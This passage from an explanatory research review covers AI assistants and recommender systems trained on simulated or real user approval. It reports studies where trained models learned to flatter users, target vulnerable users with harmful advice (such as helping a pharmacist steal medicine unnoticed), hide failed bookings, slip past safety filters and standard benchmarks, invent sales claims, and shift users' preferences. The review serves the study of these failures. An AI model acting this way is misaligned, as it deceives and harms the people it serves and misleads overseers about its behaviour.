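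| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | GPT-4o-mini | To play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Llama-3-8B | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations, each of which lasted one or two turns. After each of the assistant's answers, the user's model gave a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers used the probability *p*(*k*) that the model assigned to each rating *k*, which gives a finer measure than a single number:

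*r* = Σ *k* · *p*(*k*)

The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as if the user had clicked "thumbs up", treated the bottom sixteenth as "thumbs down", and discarded the rest. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) then made the assistant's answers in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The updated assistant held new conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

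Before training, the assistant almost always behaved well, apart from some bad advice in the third setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. Gemma-2 assistants with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour in these settings.

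### When only one user in fifty is gameable

In the main experiment every user was gameable, which is implausible for therapy conversations because many people would rather hear an unwelcome truth than praise for a habit they want to break. The researchers therefore mixed gameable users with others who gave good ratings only to good advice. The opening message came with notes about the user, which might describe a gameable user as tending to follow the chatbot's suggestions without question and another user as independent.

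Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An invented example shows when such targeting pays. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. If *g* is the probability that a particular user is gameable, encouragement pays when

3*g* > 5(1 − *g*), which means *g* > 0.625

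If 2% of users are gameable and nothing distinguishes them, the assistant does best by treating everyone well. Now suppose that 90% of gameable users mention how much they rely on the chatbot, while only 1% of the others do. Among users who mention it, the share who are gameable is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.65

That is just enough to make encouragement pay for this group.

The method of selecting conversations may also magnify a small group's influence. If the algorithm ranks all conversations together and every gameable user gives a top rating when encouraged, 2% of the conversations can supply almost a third of the top sixteenth (0.02 / 0.0625 = 0.32).

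The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In another test, half the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in whether the person liked red or blue. The assistant learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described the gameable users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more cautious at first.

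In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the assistant could tell the users apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Hiding personal details from an assistant therefore doesn't stop it from targeting people if it can learn those details during the conversation.

Targeting also makes the harmful behaviour harder to detect. Training on gameable users often had little effect on the assistants' scores in standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained assistant's scores were no different from the original model's. The test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered that behaviour.

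### Filters that changed the form of manipulation

The researchers tried two remedies. The first added examples from public safety datasets to every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the assistant's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

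The second remedy was to filter the training data with GPT-4o-mini, which removed conversations where the assistant's behaviour looked harmful. The researchers tried versions of the filter with a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, as well as one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting.

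In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the assistant learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Users may never discover this deception, whereas they will discover a false claim of success when they turn up without a ticket.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking help and advice on actions, the filter missed the subtler steering, even though its instructions for the booking setting stated that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. A current model would probably catch more than GPT-4o-mini,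 which is old by now, but any kinds of manipulation it missed would still end up in the training data.

Reading the assistant's reasoning may not solve the problem either. When researchers had a trained therapy assistant write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. The reasoning had not been part of training. It contained plenty of concern for the user, but also frequent plans to mislead them for the user's own good.

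### Users designed to be gameable

The most natural objection is that the experiment's design produced the result. The researchers wrote the prompts that made some simulated users reward bad advice, and the booking tool always failed. In the risky-action setting, a user who took the harmful step then had a good experience, which could raise later ratings. Williams and colleagues call some of these features unrealistic.

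Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. A small minority of users whose feedback can be gamed is enough, and they think such a minority plausibly exists. Some people like to have their opinions confirmed, some give a rating before the harm becomes apparent, and some may deliberately reward bad behaviour. No user can see everything an assistant does. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct.

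This reply works better for some settings than for others. In booking help, the simulated users needed no special weakness, because they couldn't see the tool's error, and real customers usually can't either. The therapy results depend much more on the prompts, which made certain users reward encouragement to steal or drink. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to identify and exploit such users if they exist and something in the conversation gives them away, but it can't show how many there are. The simulated users' tastes were also fixed, so the experiment can't show lasting changes in what people want.

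### Competing for a simulated audience

Simulated users can also show approval by choosing between messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages about the same product, candidate or news story and chose one.

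The researchers fine-tuned each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages per task for problems. The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement.

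| Task | Model | Win rate | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Figures not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
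| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80. Populist language in the campaign statements also rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

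Most of the paper's best-known pairs of figures combine results from different training runs. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that gained 6.3 points in sales increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the method that increased misrepresentation by 14.0% gained 5.9 points. In the election figures, the 4.9-point gain in votes is Llama's, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language are Qwen's. Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same run. The "sales" also come from a customer who had to buy one of two products after comparing their pitches, so the experiment doesn't show that better pitches would increase total sales.

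The large percentage increases start from small counts. A 14.0% rise in misrepresentation means about three more pitches in 1,024, and the 188.6% rise is from about 17 posts to 49. Three extra false pitches can't explain a win rate of 55.9%, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, with the false claims as a side effect.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests. Averaged over both models and training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%. But invented figures in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The harm therefore depends on the audience as well as the competition.

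The researchers also showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, with one pitch in each pair from Llama trained with text feedback and the other from the original model. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% rate with the simulated audience. So training with a simulated audience can make an assistant more persuasive to people. The test doesn't show whether people would believe the assistant's false claims, because if misrepresentation was as common in these pitches as in the larger test, only one or two of the 49 would have contained any.

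### What self-play adds

An assistant that practises on a copy of itself may find it easier to manipulate the simulated user. If it reasons about how the user will react before it answers, it does so with weights close to those that produce the reaction, so it could find a pleasing answer with less trial and error than it would need with a stranger. The copy may also favour answers in the assistant's own style, as Panickssery and colleagues' results suggest.

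El and Zou's results don't show a consistent advantage of this kind. In an additional test, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the messages and played the audience. When trained only on the messages the audience preferred, it won 58.1% of sales contests against its untrained version, more than Llama (56.3%) or Qwen (50.1%). On social media it won only 51.7%, less than either. When the audience was described by age and income, it did better than Qwen but worse than Llama on sales. The three models also differ in how well they write before training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing a model with the audience.

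What the reward measures seems to matter more than whether the same model plays both sides. In Williams and colleagues' setting about risky actions, a Llama assistant learned to manipulate users played by a different model, GPT-4o-mini. When Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 in negotiations with a copy of itself, false or inconsistent statements became rarer. The reward there came from the result of the game, not from the partner's approval.

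Simulation can overstate the danger to people. A phrase that Llama rates a 9 might strike a person as insincere, and tactics fitted to one model's habits may not work on people or other models. In the negotiations studied by Lewis and colleagues, repeating a demand in different words worked on a model that imitated people, but real people often walked away. Real customers can also look things up, and El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented facts because they know things a simulated audience does not.

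Simulated users can also understate the danger. An assistant model playing a user has no debts, loneliness or nicotine cravings to exploit. Its safety training may also make it disapprove of an answer that praises theft, and Williams and colleagues had to write special prompts to get users who approved. An assistant trained with ordinary simulated users might therefore look safe, then learn to exploit people once it is trained on real feedback. Conversations of one or two turns also leave no time to build trust. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. They think this reflects a weak training method, and expect manipulation over long conversations to become more effective as methods improve.

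A simulated user's approval or disapproval of a manipulative answer is therefore poor evidence of how a person would react. To measure the effect of self-play itself, researchers would have to train the same assistant once with a copy of itself as the user and once with an unrelated model that is equally easy to please, then compare how the two versions behave with people in a low-stakes task.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

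Real users' approval can cause the same problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the model had become sycophantic because the company put too much weight on short-term feedback. It later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

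Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. But the company went ahead because users had liked it in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different people. If users prefer flattery, asking which version they prefer won't reveal the problem.

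This diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and a commercial update involves more changes than a controlled experiment. The case still shows that feedback from real users, not only simulated ones, can push a model towards pleasing people at the expense of helping them. Unlike in the therapy experiment, the flattery reached users in general, and they complained within days. Had the model flattered only one user in fifty, far fewer people would have noticed.

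### Rating the assistant after the consequences

A simulation can also weaken the incentive to mislead, because the simulated user can find out the outcome before giving a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping advice. For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can read the specifications of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one or leaves.

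Let *s* stand for the facts, such as whether the chosen television really has 8K resolution, and *U*(*s*) for how much the purchase is worth to the customer. A rating given straight after the conversation reflects what the customer believes:

immediate rating ≈ Σ_s *b*(*s* | conversation) · *U*(*s*)

The assistant can raise this number by making the customer believe in a feature that doesn't exist. In *hindsight simulation*, another model first works out what the purchase turns out to be like, without reading the conversation:

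hindsight rating ≈ Σ_s *P*(*s*) · *U*(*s*)

The assistant's words can still affect which television the customer buys, but they can't change what is in the box.

The researchers trained Llama assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, rated the assistants and simulated the outcomes. The researchers scored the true benefit to the customer as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. With immediate ratings, one assistant reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true benefit was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true benefit rose to 0.18.

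In a variation relevant to self-play, the assistant's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes, and the benefit was still 0.12. A model can therefore help correct its own training if the assistant's claims are left out of the input to the outcome simulation. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that a copy without the shared history gave more accurate scores.

The researchers then tested two versions of the 8-billion-parameter assistant with 200 people.

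| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two assistants, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. The result also shows that deceptive habits learned from a simulated customer can mislead real people. But the setting was simple. Participants chose among a few fixed questions, the assistants' answers had been prepared in advance, and every product had a list of facts for checking the claims.

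Hindsight helps only if the simulated consequences are accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the outcome model give the assistant no incentive to distort what it tells the customer, because those errors don't depend on what it says. But the assistant can still learn to recommend whatever the outcome model overrates. In Williams and colleagues' setting about risky actions, users experienced a simulated consequence before giving later ratings, but the consequences of harmful actions were pleasant, so the assistant learned to recommend harmful actions. A new smoker may enjoy the habit for years, so feedback that comes early enough to catch a, disappointing television purchase can still miss the harm of smoking.

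Another approach is to limit what can win a simulated user over. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained sales agents for the food-delivery company Meituan to phone restaurants and couriers. The agent receives +1 if the simulated user accepts the offer and −1 otherwise. Each user has several hidden concerns, such as the cost. The user's willingness to accept falls when the agent promises too much, and it can rise substantially only when the agent resolves one of these concerns, so charm alone should not be enough. But a convincing false answer might still pass, because the simulator judges whether a concern has been resolved.

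Zhang and colleagues also train the agent to respond to concerns that the user hasn't mentioned. During training, one version of its prompt lists the hidden concerns, and the agent learns to give similar answers without the list. An honest salesperson needs this skill to address a customer's real worries. In the therapy experiment, a similar skill let the assistant tell which users would thank it for bad advice.

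## What recommender systems trained on models of their users show

The simulated users in the experiments on approval had fixed tastes, so an assistant could please or mislead them but couldn't change what they wanted. A *recommender system*, the program that chooses which videos, articles or products a person sees, may serve the same people for months, and its choices can affect their tastes. Researchers were training recommenders on models of users before language models could simulate customers convincingly, and some have tested the resulting recommenders on real shoppers.

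### Training on simulated clicks

Suppose a video site has a user who likes gardening clips. The recommender's *state* is its record of what the site has shown this user and what the user has clicked. At each step *t*, it shows an item *xₜ*. A model of the user, with hidden interests *uₜ*, then produces a click (*cₜ* = 1) or no click (*cₜ* = 0), and the interests may change:

*cₜ* ~ C( · | *uₜ*, *xₜ* )

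*uₜ₊₁* ~ D( · | *uₜ*, *xₜ* )

The recommender has access to the clicks but not to the interests. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the long-run total

*c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later clicks count. A recommender trained with γ = 0 is *myopic*, because only the next click counts.

*RecSim* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google platform on which researchers can set what simulated users like, what hidden state they have, how that state changes and how they choose, so the results depend on the researchers' assumptions. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that RecSim's models of users and items are too simple, and that without enough data the simulated population is unlikely to be accurate. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) says that modelling users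 realistically is at least as hard as learning to make good recommendations. It therefore uses artificial users designed to probe extreme cases, which can reveal what a recommender might do but not how often it would do it.

A recommender trained on a model of its users has the same basic weakness as an assistant trained on simulated conversations, because its reward depends on a model's reactions and training can exploit that model's errors. But the recommender's user model is a separate system that shares no weights with it. Developers usually fit the user model to logs of real behaviour, and it produces clicks and purchases instead of sentences. Any failure seen in these recommenders can therefore occur without self-play.

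### A shop simulator tested on real customers

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, built a simulator of customers at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and used it to train the search engine that orders products. A customer can buy something, turn to the next page or leave, and the engine receives a reward of 1 for a purchase. They first used a random ranking policy on a share of the site's real traffic and collected about 400 million records. Random rankings are presumably bad for sales, but they show how customers react to many different orderings, including some that a sensible ranking policy would never produce.

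One network learned to generate customers with search requests. Standard training made it generate the most common kinds of customer too often, much like mode collapse in language models, so the researchers rewarded it for producing varied customers in proportions that matched the real ones. A second network learned how customers respond to a page of results. A third learned to distinguish simulated sessions from recorded ones, and the simulated customers learned to behave in ways that made the two harder to distinguish. The researchers trained a model of the search engine at the same time, so that the simulated customers would react to a new ranking policy instead of repeating their reactions to an old one.

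Reinforcement learning easily found policies that did well in the simulator and poorly on the real site. The simulator was most reliable for actions like those in the records, so the researchers reduced the reward for unusually large ones:

*r*′ = *r* / (1 + ρ · max(‖*a*‖ − μ, 0))

Here *a* is the list of numbers that determines the ranking, ‖*a*‖ is its size, and μ is a threshold based on the recorded actions. With the paper's settings, ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, an action of size 1.01 earns half the usual reward. In live tests, an engine trained with this penalty always produced more sales than one trained without it. The penalty works somewhat like the one that kept Diplomacy agents close to human play, but it depends only on the size of an action, so it doesn't guard against small actions whose results the simulator predicts wrongly.

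The researchers then compared the engine with two others that had learned directly from the records. Customers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages from the engine trained in simulation, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the others, and its revenue was more than 2% higher. The team could test only two engines at a time, so these figures come from separate comparisons, and both of the other engines used fairly simple regression methods. Even so, this is direct evidence that training on simulated users can improve results with real ones, and purchases are harder to dismiss than a judge model's scores.

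Shi and colleagues also tested the engine in simulators built from records collected a day, a week and a month later, and its lead over random ranking shrank each time. With a cruder simulator, which copied customers' recorded responses directly, the lead shrank faster, and after a month the engine did worse than random ranking. The later customers were simulated too, so the experiment measures how quickly the fitted behaviour went out of date, not how quickly real sales fell.

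### Language models as shoppers

Alibaba's records allow a direct check on how well language models simulate shoppers. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 people and rebuilt the app's pages so that a simulated shopper could scroll, open products and buy. They also had the result of a live A/B test in which two ranking policies produced different click rates. They split 10,000 simulated users evenly between the same two policies and measured the difference again. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that the simulated difference equaled the real one.

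| Simulated shopper | Simulated difference ÷ real difference |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, general-purpose | 0.004 |
| Qwen3.5-2B with four earlier methods | 0.020 to 0.297 |
| Qwen3.5-2B with the researchers' own training on real sessions | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol, general-purpose | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna, general-purpose | 2.154 |

The better policy scored higher in every simulator. But the small general-purpose model showed almost no difference between the two policies, and GPT-6-Luna predicted more than twice the actual gain. The small model trained on real sessions came closest to the actual gain. The test covered only one pair of policies, so the simulators' order of accuracy could change with another pair. The researchers also used the simulated shoppers to evaluate recommenders, not to train them.

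As with a biased judge, a simulated shopper that overreacts to every product equally would do little harm in training, but one that overreacts to some products more than others would train the recommender to show those products. The A/B comparison can't distinguish these two errors.

Zhao and colleagues trained their simulated shopper using a teacher model that had a summary of what the person wanted during the whole session. This could have introduced the look-ahead bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues described, so Zhao's team kept products, prices and outcomes out of the summary and limited how far it could change the teacher's predictions. The trained shopper still predicted a real person's exact next action only 32% of the time in single sessions. In *AlignUSER* (2026), GPT-4.1 was right 21.5% of the time, and was no less accurate without a description of the person. But individual clicks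 may be hard for anyone to predict, and a simulator can get most of them wrong and still get the totals about right.

Some errors would affect a reward more directly. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also changes what the user likes, which distorts the satisfaction scores. Chen's *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that in sales chats, simulated customers standing in for people who never bought anything showed too much interest.

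Simulated users can be useful even when they are imperfect. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, gave each simulated user a daily schedule, so that the time, place and purpose of a visit affected what the user chose. They report that real users engaged more with a recommender whose settings had been tuned on the simulated ones.

### When changing the user pays

Higher engagement can mean that a site serves people's interests better, or that people's interests have changed to suit the site. Training in Virtual-Taobao could not reward the engine for making lasting changes to customers' tastes, because the simulator drew each new request from the same population, whatever the engine had shown before. For the same reason, the researchers couldn't have used the simulator to detect whether the engine was accidentally changing real customers' tastes.

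A simulator in which interests can change makes the other route available. Suppose the gardening fan clicks on 50% of gardening clips and 30% of celebrity gossip. Gardening clips don't change these rates, but after one gossip clip the user clicks on 80% of gossip. With two recommendations to make, the expected numbers of clicks are

gardening, then gardening: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

gossip, then gossip: 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1

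Gossip loses the first step and wins overall. If the second click counts only γ as much as the first, gossip wins when

0.3 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, which means γ > 0.67

With 30 recommendations and no discounting, gossip gets 23.5 clicks in total and gardening gets 15, so changing the user's interests gains far more clicks in a longer relationship. The recommender can learn to do this without any concept of the user's interests, because training makes the initial choice of gossip more likely when more clicks follow it.

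The assistants described so far trained on rewards from one conversation or a short series of exchanges, so changing what a user would want next week would have added little to their reward. An assistant that remembers its users, and whose reward depends on how often they come back, would have the same incentive as this recommender to change what they want. Simulated users who start every conversation with a fixed goal could not teach the assistant to do this, and tests with them could not reveal that it does.

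### Recommenders that learned to change simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines this effect causally. It compares a trained recommender with one given the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect users' later preferences. If the two would make different choices in some situation, the first exploits *user tampering*. In the example, a recommender that opens with gossip is tampering, because it would have opened with gardening if it had been trained without the effect on later interests.

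They tested the idea on political articles. A recommender chose 30 times between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and received a reward when the simulated user clicked. The five users had different starting tastes. A strongly left-wing user, for example, at first clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. They also wrote a rule that seeing articles from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%.

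The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, even though these users seldom clicked on them, and in the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whose tastes it couldn't change, it recommended what the user already liked. It used the same strategy with users who had not been part of the training.

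The polarising strategy got rewards similar to those of a simple rule that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the one that had drawn the most clicks on average. Yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy. A developer therefore can't assume that a recommender will leave its users' opinions unchanged just because changing them adds little reward.

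A recommender can also change who its users are. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a news site whose users visited more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't. Showing an article to one type of user also increased that type's interest in its topic. The recommender's task was to predict clicks, which it could do more accurately if hard-to-predict users left.

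The researchers compared ordinary training with *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. They used 20 recommenders and made a selection every ten steps. Each recommender learned only to predict the current click, but selection could favour those whose earlier choices had made the audience easier to predict. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, and also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more change among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy and less among those below that level.

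Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the site, and after a few hundred steps the audience was typically all one type of reader. The experiment shows that changing the training method while keeping the same measure of success can bring out an incentive that previously had no effect. Developers make similar choices when they train several versions of an assistant and keep the one with the best ratings over a month.

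### Why a short horizon may not be enough

The simplest remedy is to reward the recommender only for the next click. In the gossip example, any γ below 0.67 makes gardening the better choice. But this also keeps the recommender from planning ahead when that would help the user, just as scoring an assistant one reply at a time does little to reward asking for an order number.

A short horizon can also fail to remove the incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises the reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next, so an agent trained with γ = 0 should always defect. Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient algorithm did so, but those trained with population-based training often cooperated when the populations were large. They gave up present reward for future reward, which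 the short horizon was supposed to prevent.

Q-learning with γ = 0, which counts only immediate reward, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, without any selection between agents. This is probably because an agent that seldom changes its action mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperation is then correlated with higher reward, so it appears to raise the immediate reward. A recommender that has already moved its users towards gossip could make the same error, because its records would come from people who have already changed, and gossip does well with them.

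Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that its choices would affect another learner instead. This reduced the unwanted cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training in most tests, but it didn't work on the simulated news site.

### Penalties and the choice of baseline

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping the recommender's long horizon but penalising it for influencing users' preferences. The method first trains a network on logs to predict what a person will choose next. The network must estimate the person's current preferences and predict the choice from them, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The researchers can then simulate how those preferences would develop under a new recommender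 before anyone uses it.

To judge the change, they need preferences to compare it with. One baseline is the person's initial preferences. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, meaning the preferences the person would develop with a recommender that chose at random. Ideally, the second baseline would describe someone with access to all content and the ability to take it in, but no such person exists to provide data. If *uₜ* stands for the preferences that the recommender produces, *u*₀ for the initial ones and *u*ₜⁿᵃᵗ for the natural ones, the new reward for showing *xₜ* is

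value(*xₜ* | *uₜ*) + ν₁ · value(*xₜ* | *u*₀) + ν₂ · value(*xₜ* | *u*ₜⁿᵃᵗ)

where the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the baselines count. The recommender now gains less from an item that only the changed person would enjoy.

The experiment simulated users with a model from economics, in which they gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy. All the users started with similar preferences. The researchers made choices more predictable in two regions of the preference space, so a recommender could gain by moving users there. The table shows the average total value of the recommended items under each set of preferences, for recommenders trained directly on these users. Where there was a penalty, the three terms had equal weights.

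| Recommender | Under the changed preferences | Under the initial preferences | Under the natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved the most engagement by moving users' preferences to a single region, where they enjoyed things that would have been worthless to them at the start. The myopic recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender stayed much closer to both baselines, but its engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues consider this drop slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

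The researchers then repeated the training on the user model learned from 7,500 logged sessions, as a developer would have to do in practice. The penalty still worked. The learned model estimated the combined score of the recommender trained with the penalty at 15.15, close to the true score of 15.52. It estimated the score of the recommender trained without the penalty at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly understated the harm done by the worse one.

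The choice of baseline can reverse the result. In the gossip example, suppose an item's value is the chance of a click and there is one baseline with a weight of 1. Measured against the initial preferences, gossip scores 1.1 + (0.3 + 0.3) = 1.7 and gardening scores 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, so gardening wins. But if the site is full of gossip, a random feed would show a lot of it, and by the second step the user would click on 70% of gossip anyway. Measured against these "natural" preferences, gossip scores 1.1 + (0.3 + 0.7) = 2.1 and wins again.

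A random feed is not a neutral baseline, because it depends on what the site chooses to stock. A baseline of the person's initial preferences counts every change as a loss, including a new hobby that the person is glad to have found. An older recommender may also have shaped those preferences if the person has used the site for years. Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines will penalise some harmless changes, and offer them as a cautious starting point. Their method leaves the choice of baselines and weights to the system's designer, who may also profit from users' engagement.

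Another approach is to give the recommender no credit for influence. The developer models the person's tastes and rewards each recommendation by the clicks this model predicts, rather than by actual clicks. In the example, gossip then earns 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and gardening earns 1.0. The hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment similarly leave the assistant's claims out of the simulated outcome. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive to change people from adding an incentive to keep them the same. They generally prefer the first, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

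Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a sufficiently detailed model of someone's tastes is hard to build and goes out of date. If a person becomes interested in politics on their own, a recommender with the old model will keep showing them too little of it. Updating the model from the person's clicks would fix that, but the reward would again depend on the recommender's influence. To avoid this, developers would have to distinguish changes the recommender causes from those that would have happened anyway, which is the same difficulty as choosing a natural baseline.

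### What is known about real users

The evidence that recommenders learn to change people comes from simulations in which the researchers wrote the rules for how users change. Readers on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site always became more interested in whatever topic came first. The partisans in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment always became more entrenched in their views when exposed to the other side. Carroll and colleagues deliberately set up their environment so that manipulation would increase reward, and say that not every real setting will have that property. These experiments show what reinforcement learning does when it can gain from manipulating users, but not how often it can do so outside the simulation.

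Some studies of real people support parts of the mechanism. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Krueger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had seen a fake news story later rated it as more accurate. Carroll and colleagues cite work in which changing what people saw online affected their behaviour, mood, beliefs or preferences. However, none of these findings shows that a recommender had learned to produce the effect to get later clicks.

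Large platforms train recommenders for long-run engagement. Carroll and colleagues mention work by YouTube and Meta that brought significant improvements in live use, but a rise in engagement alone doesn't show whether people's interests changed. Virtual-Taobao offers a little evidence that a live gain from reinforcement learning doesn't imply that a system has learned to manipulate people. Its engine increased real sales after training in a simulator that gave no reward for changing lasting tastes. However, the test measured purchases, not whether customers' tastes changed.

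In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". An ordinary A/B test can't measure it, because a recommender that moves people's tastes towards gossip will get more clicks and look successful. A more informative test would give one group a long-horizon recommender and another a myopic one, then show both groups the same varied selection and compare what they choose. If the groups had started out alike, a lasting difference would be evidence that the recommenders had changed people's interests. But this test would deliberately expose people to a system that might manipulate them, and Kasirzadeh and Evans note the ethical problem with such experiments.

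## Building simulated users from human data and testing on people

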